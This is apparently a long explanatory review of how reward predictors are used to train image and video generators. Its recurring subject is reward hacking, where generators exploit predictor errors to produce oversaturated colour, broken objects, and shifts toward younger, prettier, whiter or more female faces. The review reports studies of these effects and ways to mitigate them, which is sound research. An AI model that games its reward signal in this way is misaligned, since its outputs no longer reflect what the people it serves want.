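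A wider spread of scores also doesn't necessarily change the training, because Flow-GRPO's advantages stay the same if a predictor doubles every score. The update changes only if the order of the images or the relative size of the gaps between their scores changes. The researchers also don't report whether $t$ changes. PrefPaint's distance from the labelled data at least doesn't grow just because a predictor has become more confident.

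Kan and colleagues took the opposite approach to narrow spreads when they used GRPO to train their own predictor. If the rewards in a group had a standard deviation below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, they set all the group's advantages to zero so that small fluctuations would not cause large updates. This discards some information, but it avoids assuming that small differences are meaningful.

### Training generators with HPSv3 and HPSv3++

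The better evidence for HPSv3++ comes from training generators with it. The researchers trained each of three generators with Flow-GRPO for 500 steps, once with each predictor. Twelve people compared images from the two trained versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts, and chose the image from the version trained with HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time.

The evidence from GenEval and CLIP scores is less clear.

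| Generator and predictor | GenEval at start | GenEval at its best | GenEval at step 500 | CLIP score, start to step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, HPSv3 | 0.947 | 0.970 (step 500) | 0.970 | 0.281 to 0.276 |
| Qwen-Image, HPSv3++ | 0.947 | 0.976 (step 300) | 0.968 | 0.281 to 0.261 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv3 | 0.870 | 0.893 (step 200) | 0.825 | 0.271 to 0.263 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv3++ | 0.870 | 0.908 (step 400) | 0.903 | 0.271 to 0.246 |
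| SDXL, HPSv3 | 0.869 | 0.871 (step 100) | 0.803 | – |
| SDXL, HPSv3++ | 0.869 | 0.873 (step 100) | 0.831 | – |

The last column omits SDXL because its published starting value is identical to Qwen-Image's, apparently through a copying error.

HPSv3++ delayed or reduced the decline in GenEval scores on FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, but it lowered the CLIP score more than HPSv3 did on Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev. The researchers report that stronger updates made reward hacking more likely with both predictors, and that under gentler settings people could hardly see a difference between the results. They acknowledge that generators can still exploit HPSv3++, for example through subtle structural errors and repetitive patterns.

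### Why average accuracy need not forecast training results

When Xu and colleagues trained a generator with three predictors, the more accurate predictors gave better results. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two predictors with nearly equal accuracy on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2. Their own predictor, which has eight billion parameters and writes a critique of an image before scoring it, reached 64.2%. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model four times its size, reached 64.1%. But the smaller predictor gave better results as a reward for every generator they trained.

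They attribute this to stability. The general model could give noticeably different scores to two images of similar quality, or to the same image on repeated queries, and Flow-GRPO turns such differences into advantages. The explanation is plausible, but their predictor was also three points more accurate on the text-to-image part of GenAI-Bench, which may account for some of the result.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although systematic errors affect training more than random ones. Two predictors might each be right on 80% of pairs. One makes its mistakes at random, so they largely cancel out over thousands of images. The other makes all its mistakes by overrating oversaturated pictures, so every update pushes the generator towards more saturation. The test can't reveal this difference because both predictors have the same average. A predictor that misses artifacts can similarly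 have a high average if few of the test pairs depend on them.

The choice of test pairs also affects measured accuracy, since a benchmark that mixes weak and strong generators contains many easy pairs. A general model's accuracy can also depend on how the question is put. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports that such judges' results differed by 30 to 35 points depending on which image came first. Giving the judge written criteria based on human guidance reduced the gap to about ten points.

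### Fresh human labels during training

Christiano and colleagues' remedy for distribution shift was to keep collecting human judgements while the agent trained. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Feedback Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Online Diffusion Model Finetuning*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method, HERO, trains the generator on one prompt at a time:

1. Generate 64 or 128 images for the prompt.
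2. Have a person mark each one as good or bad and pick the best.
3. Train a small network to represent each image as a list of numbers, so that the good images lie closer to the best one than the bad images do.
4. Use each image's similarity to the best one as its reward, and update the generator with DDPO.
5. Start the next batch from noise close to the noise that produced the good images, and repeat.

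For step 3, let $s_g$ be a good image's similarity to the best image, and $s_b$ a bad image's similarity to it. The loss is in effect $\max(0,\ s_b-s_g+0.5)$. If $s_g$ is 0.7 and $s_b$ is 0.4, the loss is 0.2. It reaches zero once $s_g$ exceeds $s_b$ by 0.5. The paper's formula swaps the two similarities, which is presumably a mistake because it would push good images away from the best one.

The network turns a yes-or-no label into a graded reward, so a nearly excellent image gets a higher reward than a barely acceptable one. For a prompt about a narcissus and its reflection in water, the generator succeeded 91% of the time when trained with these graded rewards, and 78% of the time when trained with a reward of 1 for good images and 0 for bad ones.

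On the prompt "1 hand", the original model drew a normal hand 11.9% of the time. After training with HERO on 1,152 labels, it did so 34.2% of the time. D3PO, an earlier method that trains the generator on fresh human judgements without a predictor, needed about 5,000 labels to reach 33.3%. On four other prompts, HERO used 512 labels each and raised success rates from between 35% and 42% to between 75% and 99.5%. For the easiest of these, mountains seen from a train window, just having GPT-4 rewrite the prompt worked 94% of the time.

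The people who gave the labels for these four prompts also judged the results. The trained generator still started from the saved noise, so the gains come from both a better generator and better starting points, and the saved noise may reduce variety. Some of the learning carried over to other prompts. After training to reduce nudity on a single prompt, the share of safe images on 14 others rose from 57.5% to 87.0%.

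HERO avoids distribution shift almost completely, because its network scores only images that a person has just labelled. It also fits one person's taste instead of an average. One evaluator favoured green mountains and another snowy ones, and their generators carried those preferences over to a related prompt. But every training image needs a human label, so the 172,800 images in Ban and colleagues' run would need 150 times as many labels as HERO used for hands.

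More recent methods try to keep the training signal up to date without asking people again. *SAIL* (2026) discusses methods in which the model being trained ranks its own new images. These rankings are easy to produce and cover current images, but they contain no new human judgement, so the model can reinforce its own mistakes.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) refits the predictor while the generator trains with GRPO. Each refit uses high-quality reference images as good examples and the generator's latest images as bad ones. If the generator starts producing a feature that the predictor overrates, the next refit can lower that feature's score. However, the predictor learns to treat even excellent generated images as bad examples, and people's taste affects it only through the choice of reference images.

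## The Janus-Pro experiments: how generators exploit a predictor's errors

A predictor's accuracy doesn't show which of its errors a generator will exploit. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, published in January 2026, Yunqi Hong and three colleagues trained DeepSeek's open model Janus-Pro with several rewards and compared the results. Janus-Pro produces an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text, rather than by diffusion, so reinforcement learning can use the probability of each token directly.

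### Four rewards and what they did to the images

The researchers trained the one-billion-parameter version four times, each time with a different reward:

- HPSv2, the human-preference predictor;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are there;
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
- HPSv2 and the detector together.

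Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked eight automatic measures, including the three rewards. When the detector or ORM was the reward, its score rose steadily while HPSv2, an aesthetic score and the DeQA measure of technical quality fell. When HPSv2 was the reward, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score rose, but the images matched their prompts less well, and the measures collapsed soon after step 1,200. PickScore and two scores from vision-language models showed no consistent trend with any reward.

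The generator trained with HPSv2 drew vivid backgrounds in saturated, unrealistic colours. The detector and ORM led to bare scenes built around the requested objects, with less variety. A detector can easily find a cup on an empty table and does not reward the rest of the room, which would explain the bare scenes.

The generator produced malformed objects and people with all four rewards. Tennis rackets were bent, people had duplicate limbs, and one picture merged a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues treat these faults as reward hacking common to all the rewards. But their score for how free the images were from artifacts merely failed to rise during training, so the generator may have had some of these faults before training began.

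### Why adding the detector helped only in part

Training on the combined reward produced smaller, steadier gains in both component rewards, but the colours were still too strong and the objects still broken. A sum of rewards penalises a fault only if at least one component does. Hong and colleagues show two images for the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", one clean and one with artifacts. HPSv2 scores the clean image 0.280 and the flawed one 0.299. The detector gives both the maximum score of 1.0, since it finds a bird and scissors in each. The flawed image therefore gets the higher combined reward whatever the weights. If the two images formed a group, the flawed image's advantage would be 1 and the clean image's −1.

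The detector does help where it measures something that HPSv2 gives little weight to, such as whether an object is missing. The researchers repeated the training on the seven-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro and tested it on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a vision-language model, rates images for realism, looks and match to the prompt. The realism score was 0.55 before training, 0.47 after training with HPSv2 alone and 0.57 after training with both HPSv2 and the detector.

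### A test on 202 pairs of images

To test how well scorers detect artifacts, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one flawed, for the same prompt. A scorer is correct if it gives the clean image the higher score, and a tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (technical quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 40% |
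| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so HPSv2 did not do measurably better than chance. The aesthetic score was higher for the flawed image more often than chance would explain.

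HPSv2 and the detector have similar accuracies but would affect training differently. The detector tied on 143 pairs and was right on 46 of the other 59, so it usually gives no signal about artifacts, but is mostly right when it gives one. HPSv2 never tied, and nearly half of its rankings would train the generator towards the flawed image.

### ArtifactReward: a question tuned on 200 images

ArtifactReward, the researchers' own scorer, is an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with carefully chosen instructions. They left its parameters alone and improved the instructions automatically, using about 200 generated images labelled as clean or flawed:

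1. Start with a simple question about whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts.
2. Put the question to the model for the labelled images and collect its mistakes.
3. Have a language model work out from some of these mistakes what is wrong with the question, and write new versions.
4. Score each version by the probability that the model gives to the correct labels. Keep the best few and go back to step 2.

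The finished instructions mention irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tell the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward comes from the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no":

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the reward is 0.75.

The researchers don't report whether any of these 200 images also appear in the 202 test pairs. If some do, the accuracy of 80% is too high, because the instructions were chosen for working best on those images. The inflation may be small, since a few sentences of instructions can't memorise individual pictures as a trained network can. ArtifactReward also had an advantage as the only scorer in the table built for this task.

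Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 changed the WISE ratings as follows.

| Janus-Pro version | Reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 1 billion | HPSv2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion | None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion | HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 7 billion | HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

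Realism rose considerably in both versions. The aesthetic rating fell, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. ArtifactReward also raised the realism of T2I-R1, a method that already combines four rewards, from 0.49 to 0.56 on the smaller version.

The table also complicates the claim of reward hacking. Training with HPSv2 alone raised all three ratings for the smaller version, so even a flawed predictor was better than no training. The larger version was better to begin with, and the same training raised only its aesthetic rating and lowered the other two.

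No people judged these images. GPT-4o's realism rating is also similar to what ArtifactReward assesses, so a generator that learned to score well with one vision-language model might score well with the other by exploiting the same errors. On another benchmark, which uses different models as judges, adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 and the detector hardly changed the perceived quality score, which went from 0.448 to 0.449 in the smaller version and from 0.462 to 0.456 in the larger.

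### How a small error becomes a large one

A predictor can rank ordinary images well and still fail as a reward. Suppose people like somewhat stronger colours but dislike garish ones, so that saturation changes their liking for an image by $0.3c-0.05c^2$, where $c$ is the number of standard deviations above average saturation. A predictor fitted to images with $c$ between −1 and 1 could easily learn only the straight line $0.3c$.

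| Saturation $c$ | Change in predicted score | Change in people's liking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 1.80 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 3.00 | −2.00 |

On ordinary images the error is at most 0.05. An error this small rarely changes which of two images scores higher, so an accuracy test would hardly detect it. But the score keeps rising at the same rate after people's liking peaks at $c=3$, so a generator that searches for high scores will go on adding colour. By $c=10$ the error is a hundred times larger.

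The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) relates this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to the survey, a predictor compresses many human standards into one number, and strong optimisation pushes the generator into the resulting blind spots.

Artifacts may become a problem in a different way. In ordinary images, broken objects probably come with other flaws, such as muddy colour or poor composition, so a predictor can score the intact image higher without detecting the broken object. Training weakens this link by improving colour and composition whether or not the objects are intact.

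Even an accurate predictor can reduce the variety of a generator's pictures. If two good pictures for a prompt score 0.90 and 0.91, the generator gets the highest average reward by always drawing the second. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues, describes generators that ended up with a single style or overexposed every picture.

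### A catalogue of visual hacks

Different rewards damage images in different ways. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), Ba, Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four scorers: CLIP, HPSv2, and two predictors of their own, ICT for match to the prompt and HP for human preference. The damage from each scorer changed little with the training method. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compares rewards for virtual try-on, in which a generator dresses a person in a given garment. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example from training with HPSv3.

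| Visible damage | Reward | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated colour, distorted sharpness, vertical stripes | HPSv2 | Ba and colleagues |
| Pixelated textures and lost detail | CLIP score | Ba and colleagues |
| Faulty edges, saturated colour transitions | HP | Ba and colleagues |
| Overly smooth transitions, little depth | ICT | Ba and colleagues |
| Bare scenes built around objects | Object detector or ORM | Hong and colleagues |
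| High saturation and contrast | Overall quality score | *When Rubrics Fail* |
| Blurred fabric patterns | Checklist of pass-or-fail questions | *When Rubrics Fail* |
| High-scoring image that breaks details of the prompt | HPSv3 | *AutoRubric-T2I* |
| Gigantic lettering | Text-rendering score | Wang and colleagues |
| Several front faces on one 3D object | Predictor that sees only flat views | Wang and colleagues |

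The two rows on virtual try-on concern the same task. A blurred garment probably passes a checklist more easily because it has no fine pattern to get wrong. A single score for overall quality rewards striking pictures, even if the garment's colours are wrong. A third reward in that comparison, based on written lists of errors, was unstable because the lists changed greatly between nearly identical images.

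A generator may also do social damage by exaggerating biases that the predictor learned from its raters. Ban and colleagues add separate checks for known hacks. Some of these checks compare the picture with one from the original generator, because gradual drift is hard to recognise in a single image.

The damage is so characteristic that Ba and colleagues were able to use GPT-4o to check for it every 100 steps. On 200 test images, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time. When it found damage, they dropped the scorer responsible and went back to an earlier version of the generator. In their main run, they dropped HPSv2 at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, leaving ICT and HP. The average and spread of the scores gave no clear warning when experts first saw damage.

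Ba and colleagues conclude that weak predictors are easier to hack. Accuracy on human comparisons was 60% for CLIP, 73% for HPSv2 and 88% for both ICT and HP, and the two least accurate predictors failed first. But HPSv2 failed long before CLIP despite being more accurate, and part of the test data came from the team that built ICT and HP.

### Is reward backpropagation easier to hack?

Hong and colleagues mention a hypothesis from 2024 that methods such as ReFL and DRaFT are more vulnerable to the predictor's errors because they use its gradient directly. A calculation shows why this is plausible. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them by 0.001, far too little to see, changes the score by a millionth. If every number changes in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.79. If the directions are random, the effects mostly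 cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.0009. The gradient gives the right direction for all the numbers at once, while a policy-gradient method has to find it by random trials.

In practice the difference is smaller, because training changes the generator's parameters and can't set each pixel freely. Policy-gradient methods can also exploit broad biases without the predictor's gradient, since a random change that makes a picture more colourful raises the score noticeably. The Janus-Pro runs used reinforcement learning and still produced saturated colour. Black and colleagues had already seen signs of over-optimisation with DDPO.

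Policy-gradient methods for diffusion and flow models may have their own source of reward hacking. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes work that traces some cases to the random noise these methods add during sampling. Too much noise leaves grain in the image, which a predictor may score as fine texture.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, note that Flow-GRPO's developers observed less reward hacking but did not analyse the cause. A fair test would train the same generator separately with each method until the score had risen by the same amount, then ask people which images looked worse. None of these works includes such a test. Reward backpropagation damages images in fewer steps, but perhaps only because it raises the score faster.

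### Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning

Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier give the wrong answer. They suspect that a predictor is least reliable where its score is sharp, meaning that a slight change to the image would lower it a lot. They measure sharpness as

$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big],$$

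where $r$ is the predictor's score, $\epsilon$ a small change to the image $x$, and $\rho$ the limit on its size. If one image scores 0.90 but could drop to 0.50 after a tiny change, its sharpness is 0.40. Another might score 0.80 and drop at worst to 0.78. Ordinary training prefers the first image, while training on the worst nearby score prefers the second.

Their method, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning, does this without changing the predictor:

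1. Generate an image and calculate the gradient of its score.
2. Move the image a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
3. Shift the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the score.
4. Calculate a new gradient with both changes in place, and use it to update the original parameters.

While Stable Diffusion 1.5 was being trained on HPSv2 with a form of DRaFT, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This fits the paper's hypothesis but doesn't establish a cause, since anything that rises steadily during training will correlate with anything that falls steadily.

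Comparing training with and without the method is more useful. On one set of prompts, the original generator had an HPSv2 score of 24.0 and a PickScore of 21.02. DRaFT raised HPSv2 to 25.6 but lowered PickScore to 20.96, a mild sign of hacking. With the new method, HPSv2 rose to 26.7 and PickScore to 21.12. On the much larger FLUX.1-dev, adding the method to ReFL raised PickScore only from 22.57 to 22.64. Seventeen people who compared images tended to prefer the new method's, but Kim and Sim call this study too small for firm conclusions. PickScore and HPSv2 are both versions of CLIP and may share errors, so PickScore isn't an independent check.

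Smoothing should help against narrow peaks in the score, but not against broad biases. In the saturation example, the predicted score rises by 0.3 for each unit of $c$. If training uses the lowest score within 0.1 units, every score falls by 0.03 but the slope stays at 0.3, so training pushes the generator to add colour as strongly as before. All the experiments used reward backpropagation, and Kim and Sim leave policy-gradient methods to future work.

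### The highest attainable score depends on the prompt

A modest score for one prompt may be the highest a good image can get for another. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest ICT score varied from prompt to prompt. Some of this variation may be meaningless, since each prompt's zero point can be arbitrary.

They argue that a common target for all prompts causes reward hacking. Their example is the loss $L=C-R$, where $R$ is the total reward and $C$ is a constant. If $C$ is higher than any good image can score for a prompt, the generator can get closer to it only by exploiting the predictor. The conclusion is plausible, but the problem with this loss is that it has no stopping point. $C$ has no effect on the gradient, so training pushes the score upwards whatever the value of $C$.

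Using the same target for every prompt does matter if the loss has a cap, as in OneReward. If the cap is 0.9 and a prompt's good images score at most 0.75, training keeps pushing their scores up even after the images are as good as they can be. Group-based methods have no target, but they can also magnify the predictor's errors once all the images for a prompt are nearly as good as they can be.

Ba and colleagues therefore set targets for each prompt. Before training, they generated 50 images per prompt and kept those that no other image beat on all the scorers together. Training then pulled the scores of weaker images towards those of the kept images. However, the best of 50 images is only an estimate of what the original generator can do. Flow-GRPO learned some spatial arrangements that the original model had failed to draw in 32 attempts, and a target fixed in advance could hold back such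 improvements. After dropping the unreliable scorers, Ba and colleagues switched to targets that can rise during training because they are taken from newly generated images.

Ten people compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the full method to the original generator 76% of the time, to training with HPSv2 74% of the time, and to training with HP alone 61% of the time. The contribution of the separate targets is less clear. With ordinary weighted sums of the four scorers, between 26% and 30% of images beat the original generator's on both ICT and HP. Giving each prompt its own target for the weighted sum left the share at 30%. The full method reached 48%, but it trained only on ICT and HP, the two scorers used in this measure.

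## Portraits: biases that predictors learn from raters

In the Janus-Pro experiments, training raised the scores of images with bent rackets and extra limbs, which no rater had asked for. A predictor can also cause problems when it predicts raters' choices correctly. Suppose people see two equally sharp portraits and usually pick the younger, prettier face. A predictor that gives this face the higher score will do well in accuracy tests because it matches their choices. But if developers treat the score as a measure of image quality, training will make faces younger and prettier. More comparisons can correct a predictor that predicts raters' choices wrongly, but they can't correct this bias, because the new comparisons contain the same preference.

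### Ranking real and generated faces

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 47 people ranked faces in 20 sets of four. Participants believed all the images were AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

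The main analysis compared only the real photographs in each set, so generation faults cannot explain the results. Participants tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, whether the instruction mentioned fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Faces that looked more trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker.

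One weakness is that people rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have given high ratings to the faces they had just put first. Photographs also differ in lighting and focus, and flattering portraits are often well made. None of the photographs had CelebA's "blurry" label, but that excludes only the worst cases.

The researchers then simulated how such choices would affect a ranking of generators. From each set they took the less attractive real face and the more attractive generated one, and treated the photographs and the generated faces as the output of two competing generators. Over 10,000 simulations, the generated faces averaged 1,561.9 Elo points and the photographs 1,438.1, a lead of 124 points that corresponds to winning about two thirds of the votes. When they instead used the more attractive photographs and the less attractive generated faces, the photographs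 led by only 12 points.

The average difference in attractiveness was 34 points in the first simulation and 10 in the second, so the two are not mirror images. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead at equal attractiveness. The researchers may therefore have been wrong to assume that participants found the photographs better in other respects. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence of a possible weakness, not as a measurement of any real leaderboard.

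Changing the raters' instruction made little difference to the simulated result. The lead was 131 points using choices from people who ranked by aesthetic preference, and 117 points using choices from people who ranked by fidelity.

### Forty edits to a face

The datasets used to train the common predictors also differ in their instructions to raters. Raters for Pick-a-Pic, the source of PickScore's training data, were told to click the image they personally preferred. The instructions for the HPS datasets combined personal aesthetic appeal with image quality and match to the prompt, while ImageReward's instructions put the least weight on personal taste.

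Mannering and colleagues tested how strongly predictors respond to attractiveness by editing 100 CelebA-HQ photographs with a network that can strengthen or weaken one facial attribute at a time. They edited each photograph for 40 attributes, such as "young", "bushy eyebrows" and "attractive", at four random strengths per attribute, which gave 16,000 images. The table shows how closely each predictor's score followed the strength of the "attractive" edit. MPS is a predictor that covers several dimensions of preference.

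| Predictor | Correlation with "attractive" | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

CLIP, the starting point for several of these predictors, did not show this pattern, which suggests that the pattern came from fitting the predictors to human choices. The developer of the LAION aesthetic predictor fitted it to human ratings, so the researchers are mistaken to treat it as another control without human preference data. "Attractive" was not among this predictor's five strongest attributes either, so not every set of human ratings seems to produce the bias.

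An edit that makes a face more "attractive" may also change its age, its makeup or the quality of the image. The researchers therefore scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five predictors whose training data included real images. In two collections, its scores correlated with people's judgements of attractiveness at 0.35. Attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores, a modest share but larger than that of any other labelled attribute.

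When each image had its own detailed caption, ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness disappeared, while the other predictors kept some of theirs. This fits the idea that instructions matter. But ImageReward also differs from the others in its training images and network, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

### Faces after training

To test whether the bias reaches generators, Mannering and colleagues used reward backpropagation to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a small face generator with PickScore. A separate network, fitted to people's judgements of faces, estimated the attractiveness of the results. The average estimate rose for both generators over three passes of training. Faces also became younger and more often female, and the face generator often turned non-White faces into White ones. Some of the rise in attractiveness may reflect better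 drawing, since training also removed artifacts, and artifacts such as misshapen eyes make a face less attractive.

The researchers next asked for "a photo of an unattractive face" and raised the HPSv2.1 score with ReNO, a method that adjusts the generator's random starting noise. With the generator PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Although HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account, its score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the faces moved away from the prompt.

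A further test used three prompts, which asked for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. Of the 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and three changed the other way.

### An audit that changed only the starting noise

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, published in April 2026, used ReNO for a larger audit. The generator's weights stay fixed throughout. Each step changes the starting noise $\varepsilon$ by

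$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\eta\,\nabla_\varepsilon\big[K(\varepsilon_t)+\lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t,p),p)\big],$$

where $G$ is the generator, $p$ the prompt, $R$ the predictor's score and $\eta$ the step size. The term $K$ regularises the noise, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score counts. A negative $\lambda$ lowers the score instead of raising it. They ran 100 such steps on three generators that make an image in a single denoising step.

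One set of prompts described people in ordinary situations, such as holding a book or eating a pizza, and did not ask for nudity or sexualised poses. A classifier sorted the images by how unsuitable they were for a workplace. Raising PickScore increased the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The increase in exposed skin was also 2.3 times as large for female subjects as for male subjects.

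The second experiment was about race. For a prompt such as "photo of a doctor", the researchers first searched for starting noise that produced a doctor of a particular race and gender. They then raised a predictor's score for the same neutral prompt. With HPSv2 and ImageReward, more than 80% of the images of Black subjects were then classified as White. Of all the images first classified as non-White, 89.2% changed to White with HPSv2, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Nearly all the images of White subjects were still classified as White.

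The researchers had to search for these starting points because the generators rarely draw such people for a neutral prompt, so almost any change to the noise might bring back the usual output. But when the researchers lowered the scores instead, non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White, which makes the predictors a likelier cause than the change to the noise alone. The differences between predictors are harder to interpret, because $\lambda$ was 5 for HPS, 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP.

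### Scoring matched images

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of images that differ mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest on average, even with prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether an image shows what the text describes, ranked White subjects highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones.

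To measure the effect of gender, the researchers fitted

$$s=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{race}+\beta_2\,\text{gender}+\beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender})$$

to the scores for each prompt, so that $\beta_2$ gives the difference between women and men. The largest differences were mostly for occupations. Predictors tended to give women higher scores in jobs that mostly women hold in the United States, and men higher scores in jobs that mostly men hold. The pattern was weaker in images that showed a uniform or a workplace, perhaps because these gave better evidence of the occupation.

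Raters can't be the only source of these differences, since CLIP and VQAScore were not fitted to human preferences. A predictor can also learn associations from the captioned web images used to train its underlying network, or from rated images that included few female pilots because the generators rarely produced them. The matched images also differ in small details, such as earrings or background, but these are unlikely to follow employment statistics.

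### From noise to reinforcement learning

The noise experiments show that raising a predictor's score can change who appears in a picture, but not how far a generator would shift during reinforcement learning. ReNO follows the score's gradient separately for each image, while policy-gradient updates don't use that gradient and affect all prompts at once. A KL penalty can also limit the shift. If a prompt asks for a Black woman and every image in the group shows one, the group's advantages don't favor one race over another.

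With a neutral prompt, however, group advantages can magnify a tiny bias. Suppose 18 of 24 images show a White doctor and score 0.72, while the other six show a Black doctor and score 0.70. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives each image of a White doctor an advantage of 0.58 and each image of a Black doctor −1.73. Real images also differ in quality, which would hide the bias in any one group. But quality differences favour different people from group to group, so a consistent bias can still add up over thousands of groups. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) reports that training of this kind can make characters look nearly identical.

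The most direct evidence on trained weights comes from video. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a video generator with several image predictors, using the gradient of the score. They first measured each predictor's average score for men minus its average score for women, in standard deviations. They then generated videos from prompts that named an ethnicity and an activity but no gender.

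| Predictor used for training | Score for men minus score for women | Share of men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Fitted to pairs in which the man always wins | +1.53 | 98% |
| Fitted to pairs in which the woman always wins | −0.74 | 65% |

Training always changed the videos in the direction of the predictor's bias, but a stronger bias did not always produce a larger change. HPSv2.1 favoured women only slightly, yet training with it changed the videos more than training with the predictor fitted to choose women every time. A predictor's bias on test images is therefore a poor guide to how much training will change the generator.

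The results for ethnicity look different from those of the noise audit. The paper's figures don't fit its own definition, which would make some groups' shares negative. The figures do correspond to whole numbers of videos if one compares each group's share with an equal split among only the groups that appeared. On that reading, 374 of 420 videos showed a White person before training, 364 after training with HPSv2.0, 390 with HPSv2.1 and 371 with PickScore. The share was already so high before training that it had little room to rise. Diversity still fell with both versions of HPS, because the few Black and East Asian people disappeared from the videos.

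### What a classifier of race can measure

All these results depend on automatic labels. Race and gender are social categories that people claim for themselves, which a generated person can't do. A classifier can only estimate how someone in a picture would be perceived, usually by choosing from a short list of labels.

Abdel Magid and colleagues used photographs of real people who had stated their own race and gender to label generated images. They averaged CLIP's representations of the photographs in each of eight groups and assigned every generated image to the group with the nearest average. This bases the labels on how people describe themselves, but it can confuse a person's appearance with the rest of the picture. The researchers had rejected skin tone as a measure because lighting affected it too much, and lighting may affect CLIP as well. HPSv2 is also a version of CLIP, so raising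 its score might change the label more than it changes the visible face.

A constant rate of labelling errors could not produce a shift of 80%. The errors would have to change as the score rises, for example because the pictures become brighter. Comparing the labels with human judgements before and after optimisation would test this. Cai and colleagues compared their labels, from three vision-language models, with people's judgements of 400 videos. The correlation was 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity, so their results for gender are more reliable.

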